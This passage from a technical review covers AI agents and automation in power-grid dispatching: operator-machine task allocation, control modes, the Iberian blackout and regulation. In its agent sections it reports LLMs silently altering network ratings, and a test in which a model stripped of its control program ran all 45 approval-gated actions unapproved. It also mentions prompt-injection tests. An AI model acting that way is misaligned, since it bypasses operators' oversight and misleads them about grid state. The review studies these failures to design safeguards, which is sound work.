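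Of the three methods, simulation is the best candidate for the main source of fault data, because engineers can compare a simulator with measurements from the real grid and correct it. The other two mostly rearrange data already in the records.

### Language models that run other software

Since 2025, several research groups have built systems around a large language model that can run other software, a component missing from Fan and colleagues' framework. In such a system, often called an agent, the model reads a request, chooses a program to run, reads the output and repeats this until it can answer. An operator could ask in ordinary words what would happen if a second line failed, without setting up the study by hand.

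Language models are poor substitutes for the software they run. *PFAgent* (2026) cites earlier work in which general-purpose models made up technical details and changed a network's specifications without flagging the change, even when they only had to write code for simple power-flow studies. If a language model changed the rating of the two overloaded lines from 500 to 600 MW, its report would no longer show the overload, even though the calculation contained no error.

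Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) set out a design rule in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* under which the language model interprets the request, chooses the tools and explains the outcome, while trusted software does all the calculations. A number may reach the operator only if it comes from that software and passes a separate check against the grid's limits. If the number fails, the system tries again a limited number of times or reports that it has no valid answer. In one of their tests, an agent for diagnosing grid failures fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of limit violations by 52.3 percent. The check can stop a bad answer from reaching the operator, but the agent did not fully repair the other 22.

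These systems give the language model different amounts of freedom:

- Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025), in *GridMind*, connect it to existing programs for optimal power flow and contingency analysis. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate project despite the name, does something similar for studies of whether a new plant can connect to the grid. Its model can run up to five tools in one turn.
- In *Large Language Model Powered Automated Modeling and Optimization of Active Distribution Network* (2025), the model translates a dispatching request for a local distribution grid into executable optimisation code. This makes the system more flexible than a fixed set of tools, but it also gives the model more places to misstate a limit.
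- The system in *Grid-Agent* (2025) looks for violations and fixes them itself by switching lines, scheduling batteries and adjusting demand. The paper presents it as an exploration and not as a finished product.

According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), Grid-Agent tries each action in an isolated environment and can reverse it before accepting it. This is a good safeguard in a simulator. On a real grid, an operator can reconnect customers who were disconnected by mistake, but they will still have lost power.

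### A language model with nine tools

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, put the tightest restrictions on the language model. Their system works on a 35-bus, 46-line twin of the Greek transmission network and calculates power flows with pandapower, an open-source program. The language model has no direct access to the twin or its databases. It can only send a structured request for one of nine approved tools or give a final answer, and a control program checks everything it sends.

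The control program rejects unknown tools and invalid inputs, stops the process after five steps by default and records every action. It also does not allow the language model to write numbers. Each result from the twin gets a label, such as F1, and the model may refer to the result only by that label. The control program then fills in the value with its unit, its time and the calculation that produced it. If the model writes a number of its own, the operator gets a standard summary of the results instead of the model's answer.

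Mylonas and colleagues tested the system on 118 tasks, including attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Over 590 runs, the main language model chose the right tools in 96.5 percent of applicable cases and completed 93.7 percent of the tasks. In a separate set of 1,416 runs with four language models, no run broke the rules on tools, number of steps, approvals or numbers. When the researchers removed the control program, the main model carried out all 45 actions that required approval without waiting for it, and the twin's results supported the numbers in only 39.2 percent of its answers. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

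The comparison is strong evidence that the protection came from the control program rather than from the model's good behaviour. But the tasks were fairly uniform. Only 87 of the 118 requests had distinct wording, and all twelve multi-step tasks used the same sequence of two tools. The tests also assumed that no attacker could tamper with the control program.

A number that comes from the twin can still be wrong for the real grid. To reconstruct an hour, the Greek twin divides the total measured demand equally among its 20 loads and spreads each type of generation equally among the plants of that type. In the three-line example, this would give a village the same demand as the city, and the calculated flows could be far from the real ones. Mylonas and colleagues treat the physical validity of a result as a separate question from its source. The control program also does not change the model's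 wording, so a correct figure can appear beside a mistaken explanation.

The four language models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor in the researchers' workstation. A grid company could therefore keep one inside its own network, which Rojas and colleagues suggest for companies whose operational data must stay there. Under the Chinese rule, a language model in the management zone could work with a twin there but could not call the live dispatching system through an ordinary network service. In the United States, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to test AI tools for grid operators partly in Amazon's cloud, AZoM reports. The tools would combine learned pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of grid physics to reduce the errors that language models make on their own.

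None of the nine tools in the Greek system operates equipment on the grid. The three that need the operator's approval simulate the loss of a line or start a forecast. By default, the operator has five minutes to approve a request, and the approval covers only the tool and exact inputs in that request. A five-minute wait does little harm for a simulation. But if a future tool could switch a real line, power flows might change before the operator approved the request, so the system would have to repeat the security check after approval.

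## How are tasks divided between operator and machine?

The Greek system leaves every action on the grid to people and uses the language model only to run studies. A system that takes over more of the operator's work needs a rule, which engineers call task allocation, for which parts of a job the machine may finish alone. For dispatching, Fan and colleagues offer a four-step procedure for working through a job and a mathematical model for assigning each part to the operator or the machine. They found little earlier research to build on. One study they cite divides dispatching tasks among shifts to even out the workload, but it assigns all of them to people.

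### A procedure in four steps

1. The system splits the current job into connected subtasks. It labels each one either as work for the machine or as joint work for the operator and the machine.
2. For a machine subtask, a trained model produces a result and the system scores the model's performance. Above a set threshold, the result goes on to the next subtask. Below it, either engineers retrain the model or the operator steps in, depending on how urgent the subtask is.
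3. For a joint subtask, the operator and the machine reach a decision together, which also goes on to the next subtask.
4. The system checks whether the job is complete. If it is not, the next subtask goes through step 2 or step 3, according to its label.

In the earlier example, one line is out of service and the other two each carry 550 MW, above their 500 MW ratings. The subtasks could be forecasting the wind, choosing a redispatch (a shift of generation from some plants to others) and writing the switching order that brings the third line back after repair.

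The description of step 2 does not specify whether urgent subtasks go to the operator or back for retraining, but only sending them to the operator is workable. Engineers would have to retrain the model in the management zone, test it and copy it back across the isolation device, which takes much longer than an overload allows. Subtasks that can wait can go back for retraining.

The score is a harder problem because the measures Fan and colleagues suggest, such as accuracy, precision (the share of the model's alarms that are real) and recall, describe a model's record over many cases. Nobody can calculate them for a single new recommendation, because nobody yet knows whether it is right. A model with an excellent record would therefore pass step 2 even when its recommendation is dangerous. To catch that recommendation, the system would need a second score specific to it, such as a confidence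 level or the result of simulating the proposed action.

### Urgent failures reach the operator late

Under this procedure, the operator receives an urgent machine subtask only after the machine has tried it and failed. The machine's computing time adds little delay, but the delay is much longer if the failure shows up only in the grid's measurements.

In the 36-bus test by Wang and colleagues, the agents could act once every five minutes, and the grid had to recover within three steps, or 15 minutes. If the first action passes the score but the lines are still overloaded at the next step, an operator who takes over then has ten minutes left. After a second failed attempt, only five minutes remain. The operator spends part of that time finding out what the machine has already changed.

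A designer could work backwards from the deadline. If the operator needs eight of the 15 minutes to understand the problem and act, the machine has seven, which is enough time to see the result of one attempt but not two. The four-step procedure contains no such deadline.

In Wang and colleagues' 62-bus test, the operator acts at once in an emergency, which avoids a late call for help from the machine. The system grades the emergency by which lines have tripped and how long overloads have lasted. This rule gives the operator all the available time but removes the machine's help when there is least time to search for a remedy. The region has 34 generators, and one action may adjust up to three of them. Wang and colleagues count 4,760 candidate actions, which matches the number of ways to pick two or three generators with at least one at each end of the region. An operator could study only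 a few of these before the deadline.

The operator and the machine could also work on the problem together from the start, so that the operator is already following it if the machine fails. In the four-step procedure, that would mean labelling the subtask as joint work in step 1, so somebody would have to foresee that it could become urgent.

### The allocation model

Fan and colleagues treat the labelling in step 1 as an optimisation problem, an approach they take from research on assembly lines where people work beside robots. The best set of labels is the one with the lowest total cost. With *aᵢ* as a shorter name for their decision variable, the formula is:

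minimise *f* = Σⱼ αⱼ Σᵢ [ *aᵢ* · *gⱼ*(*Mᵢ*) + (1 − *aᵢ*) · *g″ⱼ*(*Hᵢ*, *Mᵢ*) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *f* | Total weighted cost of the job |
| *i* | Number of the subtask, from 1 to *n* |
| *j* | Number of the objective, from 1 to *m*, such as little operator involvement, low system cost or low risk |
| *aᵢ* | The choice for subtask *i*: 1 for the machine, 0 for operator and machine together |
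| *Mᵢ* | Score for the machine's capability at subtask *i* |
| *Hᵢ* | Score for the operator's capability at subtask *i* |
| *gⱼ*(*Mᵢ*) | Cost under objective *j* if the machine does the subtask |
| *g″ⱼ*(*Hᵢ*, *Mᵢ*) | Cost under objective *j* if they do it together |
| αⱼ | Weight of objective *j*, between 0 and 1; all the weights add up to 1 |

Because *aᵢ* is either 1 or 0, one of the two terms in the brackets is always zero, and the other is the cost of the chosen arrangement.

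The formula has no value of *aᵢ* for an operator working alone, so it cannot represent the emergency rule in the 62-bus test, or the moment in the four-step procedure when the operator takes over an urgent subtask from a failed model. It also leaves out the work that people do before a subtask begins, which was large in the 36-bus test. There were more than 60,000 possible actions at each step of that test. People had already defined the areas of the grid, the permitted actions and the rules for using them. A search program then cut the list to 1,500, and the agents chose from those.

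The printed constraints do less than their place in the model suggests. They require every *Hᵢ* and every *Mᵢ* to lie between a lower and an upper threshold. But these scores are inputs, which the optimiser cannot change. If the machine scores too low on one subtask, the constraints do not turn it into joint work; they leave the whole problem without a solution. A constraint on the choice itself would be:

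*aᵢ* · δ ≤ *Mᵢ*, where δ is the lowest acceptable score for a machine working alone

The machine's score must reach δ when *aᵢ* = 1, but it only has to be zero or more when *aᵢ* = 0, so a weak machine can still take part in joint work.

Nothing in the formula links one subtask to another either. The total is lowest when the cost of each subtask is lowest, so the problem reduces to one comparison per subtask:

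*aᵢ* = 1 if Σⱼ αⱼ *gⱼ*(*Mᵢ*) < Σⱼ αⱼ *g″ⱼ*(*Hᵢ*, *Mᵢ*), and otherwise 0

A spreadsheet can do this. Fan and colleagues suggest mixed-integer programming or heuristic search, methods for problems with too many combinations to check one by one, but a designer would need them only if the subtasks were linked, for example by a limit on the operator's total time.

### An example with invented numbers

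This example uses invented numbers to show how the model behaves. The two objectives are operator effort and risk, which is the chance of a harmful error. Joint work takes 1 unit of effort and machine work takes none. For the redispatch, the risk is 0.45 if the machine works alone and 0.15 if the operator and machine work together.

With a weight of 0.2 on effort and 0.8 on risk, the redispatch has a weighted value of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 for the machine and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.32 for joint work. The value for joint work is slightly lower, so the operator takes part. The table gives the values for all three subtasks, with the machine's first and joint work's second.

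| Subtask | Risk | Cost with weights 0.2 (effort) and 0.8 (risk) | Cost with weights 0.4 (effort) and 0.6 (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the wind | 0.05; 0.04 | 0.04; 0.23 | 0.03; 0.42 |
| Choose a redispatch | 0.45; 0.15 | 0.36; 0.32 | 0.27; 0.49 |
| Write a switching order | 0.90; 0.10 | 0.72; 0.28 | 0.54; 0.46 |

With the first pair of weights, the machine handles only the forecast. With the second pair, it also handles the redispatch, and the risk of the redispatch triples from 0.15 to 0.45. The allocation changes only because someone decided to give the operator's effort more weight, while the grid, the operator and the machine stay the same.

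The switch happens once the weight on effort passes about 0.23. The allocation is just as sensitive to the estimate of joint risk. With the original weights, the redispatch goes to the machine if joint risk is above 0.20 rather than the estimated 0.15. To estimate joint risk that precisely, researchers would have to observe many operators working with the machine on the same kind of problem.

A limit on the operator's time changes the result again. Suppose the operator can take part in only one subtask and the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Joint work lowers the formula's value by 0.44 for the switching order and only 0.04 for the redispatch, so the operator works on the switching order. But an operator who took no part in choosing the redispatch may know less about the state of the grid when checking the switching order, so the joint risk of 0.10 may be an underestimate. The formula cannot represent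 this, because it evaluates each subtask using only that subtask's scores.

The label "switching order" also covers different jobs. A machine risk of 0.90 might suit an order written during an unfamiliar fault, but orders for planned maintenance follow set rules. *Research and Application of Whole-process Automatic Driving Technology* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff at the Guangzhou power supply bureau automated much of that maintenance work. Their system for the city's distribution network drafts the order, checks it, runs programmed switching steps and sends instructions over a network to crews in the field. It then files the order and updates the network diagram. The staff themselves report that this made the work safer and faster. An allocation model would need separate risks for the two kinds of order.

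### Levels between manual and automatic

Because the model has only two values, it puts very different kinds of joint work under the same label. Sheridan and Verplank drew finer distinctions in 1978 with a scale of ten levels of automation. The scale was meant to describe how far a machine can support or replace a person in choosing and carrying out an action (Inagaki, 2018). Engineers now use it for aircraft, trains, cars and nuclear plants. In 1998, Inagaki and colleagues added a level 6.5 to fill a gap they had found between levels 6 and 7.

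| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and carries it out at once |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
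| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without any human involvement |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters in a busy control room. Suppose the machine proposes shifting 100 MW to relieve overloaded lines while the operator is on the telephone to a power station. At level 5, the lines stay overloaded until the operator returns to the screen and approves the shift. At level 6, the shift goes ahead when the veto period ends, even if the operator has just learned that the power station cannot deliver. Under Fan and colleagues' model, both arrangements could count as joint work.

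At level 7, an operator who does not yet know that the machine has shifted generation may order the same shift again. Level 6.5 makes this less likely because the machine announces the shift beforehand, although it leaves the operator no time to object.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Automation in today's control rooms already varies by stage, so a single level for the whole room would hide these differences. SCADA and contingency analysis automate much of the first two stages, while choosing a remedy for an overload is still mostly manual.

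*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), a European proposal, describes the work by both levels and stages. In its version of joint decision-making, the person and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently. If the two are to learn from each other, it recommends less automation at the last stage, with the AI giving specific advice that the operator can accept, reject or change. It also describes full AI control, built from simple functions that operators can understand without seeing inside them. After a fault, operators must be able to return to lower levels and control the details themselves.

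Control rooms are still far from either arrangement. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid company TenneT, recommends ways to relieve congestion. According to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), the advice goes only from the tool to the operator. That places GridOptions at about levels 2 to 4.

### Scales for grid control rooms

*Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung* (2021), a German conference paper, defines six levels of autonomy for grid operation, modelled on those for self-driving cars. A common scale would let grid companies and suppliers mean the same thing by "highly automated". But a car has one driver with one main task, while operators at several desks in a control room handle different tasks at once. A grid company would have to assign a level to each task, because frequency control may need no operator while restoration after a blackout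 needs the whole shift.

*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* compares its assistant with the five grades of train automation, which run from manual operation without automatic protection to trains with no staff on board. It places the assistant closest to the middle grade, semi-automatic operation. It criticizes the two highest grades for aiming at autonomy, whereas its assistant is meant to strengthen the operator's own abilities. The grades also leave out teamwork between the people in a control room.

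The maturity model in *A Smart Dispatching Business Maturity Model of Dispatching Center and Its Application* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2012) grades how well developed a dispatching centre is in areas that include perception and prediction, rather than how it divides tasks between operator and machine. A centre could reach a high grade with good forecasts and still leave every decision to its operators.

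Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and how well these scales predict what happens there. The overload shows why prediction is difficult. An operator at level 5 may have ten minutes to study a familiar action or 30 seconds to study an unfamiliar one, and the chance of catching an error differs between the two cases. The scales are therefore more useful for describing a division of tasks than for choosing one.

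To divide tasks between operator and machine, a designer needs to know the task, the time available and the state of the grid. *The Future Role of Human Operators in Highly Automated Electric Power Systems* (Prostejovsky, Brosinsky and colleagues, 2019) reviews which grid states will still require human help. Koster looks at how the initiative could move between people and AI over different time frames, from day-ahead planning to real time. In the nuclear industry, designers using a method published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are expected to identify, make and document many separate decisions about what people and machines should do. Plant owners can also use it to re-examine existing assignments. This method is slower than running an optimiser, but it records a reason for each decision, which engineers can check after an accident.

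### Scoring the operator and the machine

The allocation model requires a value for *Hᵢ*, the operator's capability, which Fan and colleagues would base on skill level, emotional intelligence, tolerance and the risk of the current task. They would also model each operator's habits from past actions, spoken commands and eye movements. They acknowledge that dispatching still lacks suitable measures, and take examples from research on drivers, where software already assesses skill, tiredness and distraction.

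Some of these inputs do not belong in a score for a person. Risk is a property of the task, and the model may already include it as an objective. The paper does not define "tolerance". Emotional intelligence may help in a tense telephone call with another control room, but there is no obvious way to convert it into a probability of choosing the wrong redispatch.

Skill is easier to test. Trainers can give operators simulated faults and see whether they keep the grid within its limits, and could use the digital twin's training mode to do this. A single score would still be misleading. Roggatz, Kreienkamp and Koppelkamm (2026), who work for a German company that trains grid operators, point out that desks in a control room require different technical skills and that not every operator can serve every desk. Operators also have to communicate precisely and cooperate with other companies, and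 their abilities vary with the situation.

They add that operators must be able to go beyond the written procedures when these do not cover a situation. A score based on past behaviour might count such a decision as an error, although it could prevent a blackout.

An operator's success rate is also hard to measure precisely. If an operator handles nine of ten simulated faults correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 55 percent to almost 100 percent. In the invented example, a change of 0.05 in joint risk was enough to move the redispatch to the machine. Ten exercises cannot measure an operator that precisely, and running hundreds per operator for each type of fault would take more time than a grid company can spare.

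Tiredness changes within a shift, so an annual test cannot measure it. Eye tracking could detect drooping eyelids or long periods without eye movement. But unlike a driver, who has to watch the road almost constantly, an operator may have little to do for hours and then face a crisis within seconds, so still eyes during a quiet night do not show how the operator will respond to an alarm. Where an operator looks is also weak evidence of understanding. An experienced operator may recognise an overload at a glance, while a novice may stare at it without knowing what to do.

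To validate such a score, researchers would have to record it before operators made decisions, then check whether it predicted their errors better than simple facts did, such as the time of night and the hours already worked. Fan and colleagues report no such test.

The machine's score, *Mᵢ*, has a similar weakness. Fan and colleagues would base it on the machine's level of intelligence, its ability to handle tasks and how well it copes with new cases and other problems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model fails in 2 percent of ordinary grid states and 60 percent of extreme ones, and that 5 percent of states are extreme. Its average failure rate is then 4.9 percent, which looks safe enough for many subtasks. But in an extreme state, such as during a storm, the failure rate is 60 percent. A useful score would have to change with the state of the grid, and engineers would have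 to test the model separately in rare states.

### What a low score would do

Even an accurate score could lead to a bad allocation. In the invented example with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, suppose the operator is tired and the joint risk for the redispatch rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The weighted total is now 0.40 for joint work and 0.36 for the machine, so the model gives the redispatch to the machine because its total is lower. But the risk with the machine working alone is 0.45, so joint work would have been much safer even with a tired operator.

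The formula has only one operator, so it leaves out the obvious remedy of calling a rested colleague. It also leaves out the effect of practice. An operator with a low score would receive fewer difficult subtasks and so have fewer chances to improve.

If managers can see the monitoring scores, operators may also fear for their jobs and avoid unusual actions that could lower their ratings. Fan and colleagues also propose letting operators control the system by speech, gesture and eye movement, so the equipment that receives their commands could also collect data on their condition. Control-room staff are traditionally hesitant to accept new tools, as Cassiadoro, Kincic and Becejac (2023) observe in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, and cameras that score their alertness are unlikely to reduce that hesitancy.

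The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, but it does not treat fatigue as an emotion. It classes AI systems that allocate work according to a person's behaviour or traits as high-risk and requires measures such as documentation and human oversight. A European grid company could therefore probably use a fatigue alarm, but it would face stricter rules if the system reassigned work according to each operator's score.

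A grid company could get much of the safety benefit with less intrusion. A fatigue warning could go only to the operator and the shift supervisor, who could arrange a break or bring in a colleague. The system could then delete the data at the end of the shift. The company could use skill scores from the simulator to decide who needs more training. Neither use requires the software to rate an operator with a single number during an emergency.

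## Who holds control at each moment, and who answers for the result?

Fan and colleagues describe three modes for sharing decision authority, the power to put an action into effect at a given moment. In one, authority switches between operator and machine, and the machine may take over from a tired operator. In another, both act together, and the machine may correct what the operator does. The mode depends on the state of the grid and on what the operator and the machine can do, but Fan and colleagues do not say who chooses it.

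### Three modes of control

| Mode | Who can start a transfer | What override means | If the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching: one side has authority at a time | Either side | Taking authority back | A request for help goes unanswered, and nobody may be handling the task |
| Advice: the machine recommends, the operator decides | Nobody; authority stays with the operator | Rejecting the recommendation | Nothing happens |
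| Joint control: both act and the system blends their commands | Nobody; both have authority throughout | Unclear, because the operator's command is only part of the result | The machine's command takes effect in full or in part, depending on the blending rule |

Fan and colleagues set no time limits or default actions, so the last column is an inference from how each mode works.

In the switching mode, the operator takes over when something unlikely happens or the grid needs emergency control. If the machine's software fails or the task is beyond it, the machine prompts the operator to take over. The machine can take over, even without a request, when it can handle the task alone or when the operator is tired.

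These rules can conflict. Suppose the system rates the operator as tired at four in the morning, and then a fault occurs that the machine cannot handle. One rule would give authority to the operator because of the fault, and another would give it to the machine because the operator is tired. A grid company would have to decide in advance which rule takes priority or name a third party, such as a colleague at the next desk.

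A request for help also needs a deadline. A train can brake to a halt if its driver stops responding, but a grid has no safe stop, because customers keep drawing power and overloaded lines keep heating up. In the earlier example, two lines each carry 550 MW but are rated for only 500 MW each. If the operator did not answer within two minutes, the system could alert the shift supervisor. After another two minutes without an answer, it could shift 100 MW of generation, which engineers had approved beforehand for this overload. These times are invented, and real deadlines would depend on how long the lines can withstand the heat.

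In the advice mode, the machine learns from operators' past behaviour and recommends actions, which the operator checks. A recommendation has no effect until the operator acts on it, so the operator can override it by doing nothing. Doing nothing is harmless while the grid is within its limits, but on the overloaded lines, protection equipment could eventually disconnect one and leave all 1,100 MW on the other.

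Joint control has its roots partly in research on cars in which the driver and the software both steer. The machine works out the strategy it would prefer and predicts what the operator will do. It then chooses a combined action whose effect comes close to the preferred strategy. Fan and colleagues give no formula for this step. The simplest would be a weighted average:

*u* = *w* · *u*ₒ + (1 − *w*) · *u*ₘ

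Here *u*ₒ is the operator's command, *u*ₘ is the machine's, and *w* is the operator's weight, between 0 and 1. Suppose the operator commands a shift of 100 MW to end the overload, and the machine commands 600 MW, which would also meet the N-1 rule. With equal weights, the system shifts 350 MW, which neither of them commanded, and each line carries 375 MW. This costs more than the operator's plan and still does not meet the N-1 rule, because one line would have to carry 750 MW if the other failed.

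Averaging does not work for switching actions, because a line is either open or closed. If the operator's plan is to shift 100 MW and the machine's plan is to switch the network layout, the system might carry out half of the shift and none of the switching. Each line would then carry 525 MW and remain overloaded, although either plan alone could have worked.

Joint control also needs a rule for when the operator gives no command. If the system treats the missing command as an order to shift 0 MW, the machine's 600 MW shift drops to 300 MW for no good reason. If the system ignores it, the machine has full control without any formal transfer. Wang and colleagues call for procedures, fixed in advance, to resolve conflicts between people and machines. Those procedures would also have to cover a missing operator command.

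### A final arbiter whom the machine can correct

Fan and colleagues also describe the operator as the "arbiter and guardian" of the grid's secure operation and the "final value judge" of the machine. These roles are hard to reconcile with a machine that can remove the operator's authority or change their commands.

A takeover is easiest to justify when the operator has fallen asleep and nobody else is in the room, because nobody would hear an alarm but the machine could still relieve the overload. But a fatigue detector can misjudge an alert operator who is sitting still, and the machine could then take over just as the operator is about to act. The same system would also rate the operator and gain authority when the rating is low, so a wrongly low rating would give it more authority.

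It would be safer to let the shift supervisor decide whether a colleague or the machine takes over. The machine could take over without a person's decision only if the supervisor did not respond either, and it would then use a short list of actions that engineers had approved beforehand.

Fan and colleagues want joint control to reduce the harm from "unknown random human behavior", but an action can look random to a program that lacks the operator's information. For example, an operator who needs another 100 MW might hear by telephone from a power station's staff that the station can raise its output by only 40 MW. The operator orders 40 MW there and looks for the other 60 MW elsewhere. A program that predicted an order of 100 MW could treat the difference as a mistake and raise the order to 100 MW, which the station cannot deliver.

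Machines already overrule operators in some cases. A protection relay disconnects a faulty line whatever the operator wants, and control-room software can refuse a command that fails a security check. But relays follow fixed rules that engineers have tested, while joint control depends on predicting what a particular person will do. Refusing a command also differs from changing it. If the software refuses and displays the reason, the operator knows the state of the grid and can choose again. If it changes the command without notifying the operator, the operator is mistaken about what the grid is doing.

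Perhaps the operator decides how much cost or risk is acceptable and lets the machine choose the actions. The term "value judge" fits this reading. The operator must still be able to reject a result that misses the goal, so a machine's takeover or correction is compatible with this role only if the operator can see it and end it with a single action that the machine cannot block. Fan and colleagues' description of the modes includes no such override.

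### How little time an override can have

Operators can use an override only if they have time to notice the problem and act. The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 shows how short that time can be. The table combines ENTSO-E's timeline with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the official final report.

| Time | What happened | Manual or automatic |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power and voltage oscillated, first mainly in Iberia and then across continental Europe | Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines |
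| 12:32:00 | Voltages in Spain began to rise as large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW | Connecting more shunt reactors required manual switching |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, with 355 MW of generation | Automatic |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz | Automatic |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnected across several regions | Automatic |
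| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Load shedding was automatic |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected | Automatic |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected | Automatic |

The operators' manual measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. When the voltage began to climb quickly at 12:32:00, operators had 57 seconds before the first large disconnection and 79 seconds before Iberia began to lose synchronism with its neighbours. One expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that deciding on and operating the reactors by hand takes too long for events this fast.

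Software would also have had trouble reacting in time. According to EPRI, an American electricity research institute, the tools that help operators follow the state of the grid typically run every five or ten minutes or when an event triggers them. A tool on a fixed five-minute cycle would have had only about a one-in-five chance of starting within those 57 seconds. In the Greek system, an operator has five minutes by default to approve a request, and that period would have ended after the blackout.

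The voltage limits also gave operators little warning. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. An operator who waited until the voltage exceeded the upper limit would therefore have had at most 5 kV left before some plants were allowed to disconnect.

Under Fan and colleagues' switching rule, a rare emergency like this one would go to the operator, as in the 62-bus test, but in Spain the operator would have had no time to act. The expert panel behind the final report recommended automatic control of the reactors, which needs a fast and reliable control rule but no AI. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, argued that its reactors had worked correctly and could not replace the continuous voltage control that power stations were supposed to provide.

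Operators might have had a better chance earlier. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. EPRI notes that a generator became unavailable the night before and nobody arranged a replacement. The number of scheduled units that controlled voltage was the lowest recorded in 2025. A decision aid that flagged this weakness the previous evening would have given people hours to respond, for example by starting another power station. Engineers would have had to decide beforehand what the automatic controls should do in the final minute.

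### Responsibility without a single culprit

ENTSO-E's final report is a technical investigation, and it leaves liability for the blackout to the national authorities. It found weaknesses at conventional power stations as well as renewable plants. Some conventional stations gave less voltage support than the rules expected, but the rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond and set no financial penalty. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* describes a failure of systems and processes. It makes grid companies responsible for preparing for difficult conditions and regulators responsible for approving rules that make this possible.

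An AI system would add the supplier of the model, the engineers who trained it and the people who maintained its data. Dispatching by people has a fairly mature system for assigning responsibility, according to Wang and colleagues. Because hardly any such rules exist for machines and hybrid systems, they propose a new system that covers:

- the algorithms, the data and the design process;
- regular inspections of whether the machine meets its specifications;
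- whether those specifications have the desired effect;
- the way people train and use the models, and problems that emerge along the way.

Checking whether the specifications work is particularly useful. A model may meet its specification by recommending an action within one second, even if operators need five minutes to check each one. The model would pass an ordinary test, but inspecting the effects could reveal that nobody was checking its advice.

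These proposals would help investigators find where an error began, but they do not settle who should pay for the damage or face discipline. Wang and colleagues describe a dispatching centre with separate departments for dispatching, planning, automation and protection. If the automation department installs a model with an outdated line rating from the planning department and an operator follows its advice, an inspection could trace the error through all three. The company would still need a rule for dividing responsibility among them.

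### What the law requires of operators

China's grid dispatching regulations (*电网调度管理条例*), which the State Council issued in 1993 and revised in 2011, assign control to people. Operators need training and a certificate before they may work a shift. In an emergency, such as an overloaded line or a voltage outside its range, the operator on duty may change the generation schedule, start or stop generators and restrict supply. Staff at power stations and substations must follow the operator's instructions. If they think an instruction would endanger people or equipment, they must immediately tell the operator who issued it, and that operator decides whether it stands. Operators who neglect their duties face disciplinary action or, in serious cases, criminal charges.

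Automatic generation control has long worked alongside these regulations, so they do not require an operator to approve every signal to a generator. Advice from a machine also fits the regulations easily, because the operator still issues the instruction. A machine taking over from a tired operator is harder to fit, because if a power station warned that the machine's order was dangerous, the regulations would require a decision from the operator on duty, whose authority the machine had just removed.

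North America's reliability standards are also written for human operators. Under standard PER-003, grid companies must staff their real-time operating positions with people certified by NERC. Standard TOP-001 makes the company that operates a transmission grid responsible for keeping its area reliable, either by acting itself or by issuing operating instructions. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so under this definition a machine can draft one but a person has to issue it.

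Companies bear the duties in these standards and the penalties for violating them. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), an article for companies that own power stations, treats as an open question whether a violation caused by an AI system would have the same consequences as one caused by a person. Companies risk substantial penalties even for unintentional violations. Regulators consider, among other things, a company's past record, whether it reported the violation itself and whether it had a compliance programme. A company would therefore be unlikely to escape its duty by blaming the software, but evidence that it had tested and supervised the software might reduce the penalty.

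NERC's cybersecurity standards also require strict controls on access and changes for software that can access important grid systems. Mondaq notes that companies may find this difficult if they update a model often or run it with little human oversight. Frequent retraining keeps a model current, but each new version needs approval and leaves investigators a different program to examine.

Guidance specific to AI is still developing. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes SAFERai.power, an EPRI initiative of which NERC is a founding member. The initiative plans a framework of risks, levels of autonomy and safeguards, and templates for suppliers and grid companies to document the risks of each system. A company that followed these shared assessment methods would still have to meet the reliability standards.

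State regulators have begun by asking utilities what AI they use. Mondaq found no state utility commission with specific guidance on AI in operations as of August 2026, although Arizona's had opened an inquiry. In September, New York's commission ordered utilities to report on their AI systems twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked for a similar review in October, which would cover how much human oversight each system has. These inquiries cover far more than dispatching, including customer service and equipment inspection.

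### When is a decision aid a safety component?

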